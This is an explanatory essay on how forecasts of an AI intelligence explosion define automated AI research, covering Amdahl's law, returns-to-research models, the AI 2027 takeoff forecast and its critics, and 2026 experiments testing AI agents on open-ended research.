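# How AI takeoff forecasts define automated AI research, and how the definition changes the predicted speed

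## What a forecast has to decide before it can speak of automated AI research

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a takeoff forecast estimates how long that will take. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many current forecasts rest on a narrower version of his argument, in which AI only needs to become good at AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of improving AI, for progress to speed itself up. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models already use their own systems to do parts of this work.

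Forecasters who accept all this still predict very different speeds. They disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly good research ideas run out, and partly because they define "automated AI research" differently. One forecaster uses it to mean a program that writes all the code, while another means a company that no longer needs human researchers. The boundary of a forecast separates the work and inputs that count from everything else, and a forecaster has to make four choices to draw it.

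### The work behind a better model

An AI company improves its models mostly through experiments. Researchers test an idea on a small model, test it again on a larger one if it helps, and use the ideas that still help in the long training run that produces the next product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

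We need a list of the parts of AI research before we can say which ones AI has taken over. Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Its closest entry to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose tasks are so broad that almost any work with a computer would fit. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) attempts a more detailed list, splitting the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks. The descriptions in the middle column below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of coding agents by the same scheme. The right-hand column follows one hypothetical idea through the cycle.

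| Category | The work | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Find out whether more worked mathematics in the training data makes a model better at coding |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specify several data mixtures and a small model to try them on |
| Build | Code and datasets | Collect and clean the mathematics, write the training script |
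| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Train the small models, restart the runs that crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Judge whether the gain is real and would survive at full size |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Argue for putting the mixture into the next big run |

The list breaks each category into specific tasks. "Run", for example, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining large clusters of chips, and doing the engineering that keeps a public service online. The list splits a task wherever AI seemed likely to automate its pieces at very different times. It divides tasks that seemed to need some "taste" especially finely, because people disagree most about those.

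They also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is useful for looking things up. At 2, it assists while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective and concede that the list describes how people do research. An AI workforce might never need to write a memo, and it might make progress in ways unlike anything on the list.

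### The four choices

The most visible choice is which of these activities the AI has to perform. A forecaster who cares about coding needs "Build" and much of "Run", while one who cares about research as a whole needs the other categories too. This makes a large difference because some categories look harder to automate than others. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, and all eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. The sample was tiny and the interviews are two years old, but forecasters still treat implementation as easier to automate in their models.

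Forecasts can also leave some activities out of their definition of AI research. Owen excluded chip design to keep his question tractable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

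A forecast must also decide how to treat inputs other than research work, such as chips for testing ideas (experiment compute), data for models, and the money that pays for both. It can let these grow at their expected rate, freeze them to isolate the effect of better software, or leave them out of the equations. Freezing an input is easy to confuse with leaving it out. If the stock of chips is frozen, a workforce that has grown tenfold must share the same chips, whereas a model without experiment compute has no such limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) leaves out experiment compute and acknowledges that his model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues do consider that possibility. They think the limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible if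 experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they do not think anyone yet knows whether experiments must. Money can loosen the constraint, and Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which make better models.

Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guesses about 3.5 times, because R&D depends on compute as well as labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of around 5 and disputes an Anthropic estimate that would put the figure at about 40. None of these is a measurement, but they differ by roughly a factor of ten even though they all concern the same laboratory and the same doubling of pace.

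A forecast also has to decide how well AI must perform and at what cost, and forecasters are often vague about both. Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. (A company might still employ people after that point, because adoption is slow or the law requires it.) Cost belongs in the definition because it determines how many copies of the AI can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, per day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a working day's worth of research. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold allowance for error in each direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands. These estimates hold only if an expert-level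 system costs no more to run than today's systems. If it cost a thousand times more, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, which would still be a large laboratory.

More researchers cannot always make up for less skilled ones. Tadepalli points out that in the standard economic models of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. So it matters a good deal whether a forecaster requires AI to match a typical researcher or the best one.

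Finally, a forecast has to decide how much human involvement automated research can include. A company could reach a 4 on all of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks and still have a person supervising each of them. Some forecasters would call that research automated, while others would wait until the scores reached 5. People might also keep certain decisions, such as whether a new model is safe to release, for reasons unrelated to ability, and a forecaster has to say whether research with such a checkpoint still counts as automated.

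### Partial automation and Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows why the choice of activities has so much effect on speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it holds for any job with a fast part and a slow part. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes m times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

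If half of a 100-hour research project is coding, an AI that codes 100 times faster than people cuts those 50 hours to half an hour. The other 50 hours don't change, so the project takes 50.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.98. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only to 1.998, and no coding speed could raise it above 2. Widening the range of work the AI speeds up has a much larger effect. If the 100-fold speed applied to three quarters of the work, the speed-up would be 3.9, and at nine tenths it would be 9.2.

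The figure of half has some support from Owen's interviews. Some of the people he interviewed described their work in ways that suggested capable engineering agents could take over half of their hours or more, though one warned that the overall effect could be much larger or smaller than a count of hours implies. Better counts would still help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 proposal for what companies should track, includes researchers' time allocation among its metrics. The slow share of the work also changes as automation advances. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing part of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

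The law is strict in one respect that researchers might escape. It assumes that a project needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, so that extra coding is worthless once the coding is done. In practice a team with nearly free code could try twenty variants of an idea where it would once have thought hard and tried two. Tadepalli's model allows for this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. If people alone can do a share s of the tasks, and AI labor is unlimited on the rest, research output can rise to at most

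(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff would produce alone. At σ = 0 there is no substitution and the ceiling is 1/s, the same as Amdahl's. At the value Tadepalli uses in his calibration, 0.61, automating half of the tasks gives a ceiling of about 5.9 instead of 2. Two forecasters could therefore draw an identical boundary around coding and differ threefold on what lies beyond it. In both versions, though, the human share sets a ceiling that no amount of computing removes.

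### Returns to research and the closed loop

Amdahl's law describes a single jump in speed. Predicting whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards requires a model of how research improves AI and how better AI leads to more research.

Software progress means improvement in algorithms and data that yields more capability from the same hardware. One way to measure it is to track how much computation a fixed result requires. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the basic text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company with ten times the chips and software 700 times as efficient has 7,000 times the effective compute.

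Most of the formal models use some variant of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the level of software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra effort helps; it is below 1 if additional researchers mostly duplicate one another. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role plainer:

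growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Each improvement in A makes the denominator larger, so effort has to grow for software to keep improving by the same percentage each year. Growth stays steady when E^λ rises in proportion to A^β, which means that A rises in proportion to E^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which doubles together with current effort when growth is steady. Doubling the effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is one half.

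Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of E, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is to say if r is above 1. Each doubling of software then adds more researchers than the next, harder doubling requires. With r below 1 the new researchers are too few, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With λ set at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the equation gives these times:

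| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Forecasters use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from better software alone, on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in one example, averages from three subfields of AI, which puts r near 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises more than tenfold in about 17 months. The true value of r is disputed, but it must eventually fall below 1 because software cannot improve without limit on a given machine.

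The value of r depends on some of the boundary choices. Chan and colleagues count only labor as research effort, and note that this gives a lower r than counting labor, data and compute together. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, instead uses dollars of investment per year. A value of r estimated for one kind of input can't be used without adjustment in a model that has another. Existing estimates for AI also measure A by training efficiency, or how little computing it takes to produce a model of given ability, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how little computing it takes to *use* the model. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two.

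The largest assumption is that the loop is closed, meaning that humans no longer do any of the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. Under their condition, progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product of three factors is above 1: the return to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They calculate that meeting this condition would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise R&D productivity by at least 15%, and they roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents arrived at 9%. This does not contradict Chan and colleagues, whose tenfold acceleration begins only after full automation. Tadepalli reaches a related result in a different way, finding that AI must both take over new research tasks fast enough and become cheaper fast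 enough at the tasks it already does, and that neither can substitute for the other.

Forecasters usually report their results as a takeoff duration, the time between a starting milestone and an end point, both of which they choose. Suppose that AI takes over coding in January and all of research in July, and far surpasses people at everything by the following January. The same events count as a twelve-month takeoff if measured from the automation of coding, or a six-month takeoff if measured from the automation of all research.

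### An AI that runs every experiment while a human picks them

An AI might write and run every experiment in a laboratory while a human researcher reads the results and picks the next ones. On Epoch AI's scale, it would earn a 5 for most of "Build" and "Run" and much less for "Decide". Suppose a typical project used to take 100 days, of which people spent 50 on coding and tending runs and 10 on choosing experiments, and computing took the other 40. These figures are invented and assume that nothing overlaps. The AI does the coding and tends the runs 100 times faster than people did.

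| | Speed-up without machine time | Speed-up with machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Human picks the experiments | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| AI picks them too, 100 times faster | 100 | 2.5 |

A forecaster who leaves experiment compute out of the model would conclude from the left-hand column that the human is preventing a 100-fold acceleration. With the same AI and experiment compute included, removing the human makes little difference, raising the speed-up from 2.0 to 2.5.

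The speed-up could be even smaller because AI researchers need chips too. If the company ran them on half of the machines it had reserved for experiments, the computing would take 80 days instead of 40. With the human still picking, the project would then take 90.5 days, so a system that codes 100 times faster than people would make the project only 1.1 times faster.

On the other hand, ten days is a poor measure of what the human contributes. The researchers in Owen's study said that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to whether a project succeeds. It requires what forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. If the AI had enough research taste to make half of the experiments unnecessary, the computing would take 20 days, and the 2.5 in the table would become almost 5. Amdahl's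 law doesn't account for this kind of improvement because it applies to a fixed list of tasks.

The growth equation doesn't settle the matter either while a human still does the choosing. The project always takes at least the ten days spent choosing, so research effort stops rising in proportion to software, and an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration. A forecaster whose starting milestone is automated coding would say that the takeoff has begun with this AI, while one who waits for full automation would say that it has not. If the laboratory keeps a person in charge of the choosing as a matter of policy, it may never reach the full-automation milestone.

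## AI 2027: the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain where the scenario's speed comes from. They assume that in March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can do all of its coding, and they estimate how long it would take to get from there to an AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Their median is about a year. (In December 2025 they published a successor model, which draws some of the lines elsewhere.)

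### The four milestones

| Milestone | The work | How good | Speed and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding tasks in AI research, including implementing experiments, but not having ideas or setting priorities | As good as the company's top coder | 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of an AI researcher | As good as the best human researcher | The same |
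| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same job | Above the best researcher by twice the distance between the best and the company's median researcher | The same |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task | Above the best professional by twice the distance between the best and the median professional in the whole field | Roughly the same |

The 30-fold speed refers to the time taken to finish a task, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to run, so the AI does not have to think or type 30 times faster than a person. The AI must also have enough range to match other top coders whose skills differ from the best one's. With 30 times as many agents as a staff made up entirely of top coders, each working 30 times as fast, it would provide 900 times that staff's coding labor.

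The 5% is Kokotajlo and Lifland's projection of the share of compute AI companies would use for AI labor at about that time. They expect OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. Five percent of those could run 200,000 copies of a researcher-level AI, which they equate with 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. That is 30 agents for each of about 1,700 human researchers. Most of the chips would remain free for experiments and training.

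Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish the superhuman coder from the superhuman researcher by splitting AI research into two activities. Experiment implementation is coding, running and monitoring experiments, and experiment selection is thinking of ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. The superhuman coder takes over implementation, while people keep most of the selection. They expect implementation to be automated first because companies have plenty of code to train on and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. In their main case, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents that carry out their ideas.

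The takeoff forecast does not require research taste in its definition of a superhuman coder, but it projects that the first one will have about as much as a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion piece on when the coder will arrive, puts it at the 50th percentile or higher. It also compares the number of agents with the number of "research engineers", where the takeoff forecast uses "researchers". These discrepancies are small, but a coder with more taste starts closer to the next milestone, and a smaller human headcount lowers the number of agents required.

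The two later milestones depend on gaps in skill, which Kokotajlo and Lifland measure as ratios. If the best researcher at the company is worth three median ones, a gap twice as large means multiplying by three twice. A superintelligent researcher, which is ahead of the best human by that larger gap, would be worth nine of the best human researchers, before counting its speed and its copies.

### The progress multiplier

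Kokotajlo and Lifland measure how much these systems speed up research by comparing the leading AI company with a hypothetical version of it whose staff work without AI. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI would need to match one week of software progress at the company with AI.

Neither company is allowed to add much computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a limit of about 1% on its total compute and on the size of its largest training run, which is enough to try out better algorithms. The definition therefore excludes new data centers, better chips and much larger training runs. They leave hardware out because it is slow to build, the same reason Chan and colleagues give.

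The company without AI still has AI models, but they may play only what AI 2027 calls a "static role". They can generate synthetic training data, serve as the subjects of experiments, or act as the teacher in distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. They can't suggest or rank ideas, implement experiments, or improve the training process. This restriction is meant to make the multiplier measure the work that human researchers do today. Better synthetic data from a better model therefore benefits both companies and cancels out. Lifland later said he was unsure that this was the right choice.

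The comparison also needs a fixed human workforce. If a company dismissed half of its researchers because AI had made them redundant, the no-AI version of the company would slow down, and the multiplier would rise even though the AI had not improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by giving every company's no-AI version the staff and chips that OpenBrain would have had if earlier growth had continued. They call their clarifications inelegant, and this one means that the multiplier doesn't describe any actual company's situation.

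The multiplier applies to software progress, not to AI progress as a whole. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to growing training compute. If compute kept growing at its usual pace, a software multiplier of 5 would raise the overall pace only threefold, and 25 would raise it thirteenfold. The multiplier is also relative to what people could achieve at the time, when the easier discoveries may be gone, so a multiplier of 5 does not mean five times today's pace.

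### How the coder gets a multiplier of 5

By definition, a superhuman coder is at least 30 times faster than a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it speeds up coding about 100 times once its extra copies and higher skill are included. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to do next. To estimate how much less, Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways that coding this fast would get more research out of the same chips.

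| Effect | Multiplies progress by | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | The company can put all its chips on its most valuable project for a while |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams shrink their experiments and favor research that needs less compute |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | AI catches bugs before a run starts and stops runs that have already given their answer |
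| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Each run tests more variables or rules out more explanations |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of one system share the same blind spots |

The largest effect comes from giving the most important project more of a company's chips. Suppose that project now gets 20% of them. Giving it all of them today would make it perhaps 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while the team wrote code for the next experiment. Once coding takes almost no time, the next experiment can start as soon as the last one ends, so five times the chips can make the project about five times faster.

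Multiplying the five guesses gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. That interval assumes the errors in the guesses are independent. If every guess were at its low end, the product would be 1.9, and if every guess were at its high end, it would be 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the interval. They think 5.8 might be too low because a coder would also help a little with choosing experiments and could build richer training environments. It might be too high because of unknown bottlenecks, and because the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman researcher. They settle on 5 and call it "just a guess".

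### How the researcher gets a multiplier of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate the superhuman researcher's multiplier. One starts with the coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplies it by factors for better-designed experiments, further compute savings and better research taste. Research taste alone contributes a factor of 2 to 8 for the quantity of thought and 1.5 to 5 for its quality. The product is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. This seemed too high to them, and they gave more weight to the other two methods, which rely on four small surveys.

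| Who answered | Number | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to a Twitter poll | 185 | Research speed with 10 times the compute | Between 1.2 and 2 times as fast |
| AI safety researchers on Slack | 6 | Research speed with 10 times the compute, and with a tenth of it | 1.18 times and 0.6 times as fast |
| Friends of the authors who work or worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | 8 | A company whose staff are all as good as its best, against one whose staff are all at its median | 6.25 times as fast |
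| Current or former employees of frontier companies | 5 | AI progress with 30 copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast | About 5 times as fast |

The method they call "surveys on subquestions" begins with a simpler case, in which a digital copy 30 times as fast replaces every person at OpenBrain. The chips are no faster, so each copy has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour it experiences. The Slack poll suggests that cutting compute tenfold reduces research speed to 0.6 of its former level. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 0.4, since the people they asked probably need less compute than frontier researchers do. They then extend it to a thirtyfold cut by calculating

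0.4^(log10 30)

The forecast gives the result as 0.22, but it is about 0.26, so the fast copies would make progress about 7.7 times as quickly, rather than 7. The forecast then multiplies this speedup by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and by a penalty of 0.25 to 0.95 for their similarity. Its total is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. Correcting the arithmetic raises the total to about 29, a trivial change compared with the width of the interval. Lowering the poll result from 0.6 to 0.4 had a much larger effect, because at 0.6 the fast copies would be 14 times as productive as the human staff and the total would exceed 50.

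The remaining method uses the survey of five employees that Davidson and others carried out in March 2024. The survey described almost the same situation, and the answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average because the question concerned all AI progress rather than software alone. They then multiply the result by 2.5 because a superhuman researcher matches the best employee rather than copying everyone. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

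The authors were surprised at how closely 26 and 24 agreed, and chose 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures include the same factor of 2.5. That factor is the square root of the eight friends' figure of 6.25, and it assumes that a normal company is already halfway between having only median researchers and having only the best. If better researchers made no difference, both methods would give about 10.

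The survey of five also casts some doubt on the coder's multiplier. Respondents estimated the overall speed-up as well as separate effects, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. Their separate estimates typically multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct answer of 5. People seem to overestimate a speed-up when they break it into parts and multiply. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this method to get both the 417 that they set aside and the coder's 5.8, and they had no other method to check the 5.8 against. If the 5.8 is inflated to the same degree, the coder's multiplier is closer to 2.

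The eight friends estimated a 3.25-fold difference between an all-best and an all-median company from research taste alone. The first of the two later milestones, a superintelligent researcher, is two such steps above the best human. Two steps give a factor of about 10 (3.25 squared), which raises the multiplier to 250. A somewhat smaller factor of 8 raises it to 2,000 for the second, full superintelligence.

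### From 118 years of research to one year

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the multiplier to an estimate of how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. They assume a fixed staff, fixed hardware and no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder.

| Gap | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Median calendar time |
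|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The 4 years is an average over several possibilities. AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. It gives a 25% chance that the missing skills need only new training environments, which people could build in about 2 years. It gives a 30% chance that those environments need more compute than the coder's training did, so better algorithms have to come first, and a 30% chance that the gap is a real scientific problem. Either of these last two would take about 5 years.

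The 19-year figure is based on diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about 10 years' worth of research to produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher and 5 more to match the best, which multiplies the cumulative effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large as the one between median and best, so the cumulative effort has to multiply by 1.5 twice, growing from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. The 95-year figure comes from a similar calculation, with more guesswork about how much further away superintelligence is.

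The simulation raises the multiplier smoothly as research proceeds. For a gap of H human-only years, over which the multiplier climbs from m to M, the calendar time is

(H/m) × (1 − m/M) / ln(M/m)

With H = 19, m = 25 and M = 250, this gives 0.30 years, and the last gap gives 0.16 years, both matching the simulation. The first gap is 0.40 years, but the chance of a zero-length gap lowers the median to 0.3. The last gap's 95 years of human research therefore take about two months, while the first gap's 4 years take nearly twice as long because the multiplier is still small.

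The median lengths of the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028. The total is longer because each gap has a small chance of taking extremely long, which raises the median of the sum above the sum of the medians. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also surveyed professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Three of them expected that getting from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent researcher would take 11.5 years with humans alone and one year with AI help, an average speed-up of roughly 12. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figures for that gap imply a speed-up of about 60. The forecasters predicted a slower takeoff because they expected much less acceleration, even though they thought the research would be easier.

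### Can slow steps cap the multiplier?

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected to these speeds in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Building a better model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. In one of his examples, AI R&D consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so by Amdahl's law AI can speed up progress by a factor of at most 100. For a factor of 2,000, the activities that AI can't speed up could make up no more than 0.05% of the work.

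Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this kind of argument. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help implement them. If implementation takes half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to 2. But the law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and better taste improves the list. If the experiments are ten times as informative, progress is ten times faster even if nobody saves any time.

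This is correct, but the superhuman coder can't make much use of it, since its definition leaves the choice of experiments to people. The coder can still get more out of each hour of computing by running smaller, cleaner and more elaborate experiments. According to the guesses in the reply, these three effects multiply to about 3, which supports a single-digit multiplier for the coder if the guesses are right.

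The later milestones depend on how far research taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of it leveling off among the best people, and guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than those people do. This is a long extrapolation from differences between human researchers, mostly as estimated by eight of the authors' friends. Newman adds that AI will probably develop taste late, and that taste can't make up for every kind of slow work. For example, a company that can't tell whether its model's answers to subjective questions are good will struggle to improve them, however well it chooses its experiments.

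The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer in the comments on Newman's post. A superhuman researcher can by definition do everything human researchers do, including the ten stubborn activities. It also works 30 times as fast. Speeding up the last 1% of the work thirtyfold raises the limit on the overall speedup from 100 times to 3,000 times. Newman agreed that Amdahl's law does not limit such a system. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew the objection and explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean what people with that job title do.

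### How much a "coder" and a "researcher" have to do

In a long discussion of the terms, Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman researcher would have to be "better than humans at basically everything except vision", later softening this to competitive with the best human experts. Newman said he would never have guessed this from the forecast and asked for a list of the activities in scope. Lifland replied that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI R&D, but probably not data collection. He had not put much effort into defining the exact scope. He thought it mattered less than Newman supposed, because he expects AI to become good at these activities at around the same time and considers research taste a fairly general skill.

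The superhuman coder would also need broad abilities. Lifland pointed out that a coding project lasting months has few intermediate results that are easy to check, so an AI that can handle one has to learn the kind of judgment that vaguer work requires. He gave this as a reason to expect other skills to follow soon after coding. Newman also concluded that a superhuman coder would have to be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. Such a system would be much more capable than a very fast programming assistant.

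Reading the definitions broadly makes the multipliers easier to believe, because it leaves no slow human work to hold the AI back, but it also makes the milestones harder to reach. Newman still has trouble accepting the very high multipliers, though he allows that his intuition may be wrong, and he might now estimate longer human-only times too. The superhuman coder's arrival is also in question, since nobody will have one to help build the first. In a later Second Thoughts essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that automating 80% of an engineer's work would not come close to making AI R&D five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. He is right on that point, since by Amdahl's law 80% automation gives at most a fivefold gain in the engineer's own output. Forecasting either an early milestone or a large multiplier takes fairly little evidence, but forecasting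 both takes more than AI 2027 provides.

Even on the broad reading, a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit progress, and Greenblatt considers this the real issue. He thinks that excellent taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, though he also finds the AI 2027 multipliers too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speed-ups by describing a company with the same total compute as a present-day laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than the laboratory should expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make much more.

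The argument depends on extra labor helping about as much as missing labor hurts, which may not be true. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations* suggested that research could be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. That number has not grown along with total compute, because the largest models have grown too. More and faster researchers on the same chips could choose those experiments better but could not run many more of them.

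### Coding without research: two experiments from 2026

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI can now do the parts of research beyond coding. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

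The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, to grant an extra day, and to ask for more readable writing. Of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

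The research was poor, and the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable, even similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, with about 110 hours left. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

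This is roughly the split that Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted, with implementation well ahead of selection. It doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is a superhuman coder, because Kirgis and colleagues did not compare it with a top engineer or test whether it was 30 times as fast. Setting up experiments for a conference paper is also easier than working on a frontier company's training code. Some of the failures are hard to classify as implementation or selection. The agents lost track of instructions and mismanaged their time and budgets, which sounds like a problem with running experiments, but testing a promising idea on too little data could be bad implementation or bad taste. A forecaster who judges only the code would miss the failure when an agent writes flawless code for an experiment that could never answer the question.

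Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and Newman is one of their coauthors. They reran the table-data project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool. It found better data but again ran experiments too small to settle the question, this time because it had used up its budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had restricted its use for frontier AI research.

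The experiments also give some evidence about how long the step from coder to researcher might take. Kokotajlo and Lifland worry that companies will have no reliable way to score research, which would make it hard to train an AI to do it well. In these experiments, the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI can recognize bad research before it can do good research, a company could use the reviewer's verdicts as a training signal, and the step might take less than 4 human-only years. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to show their reviewers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

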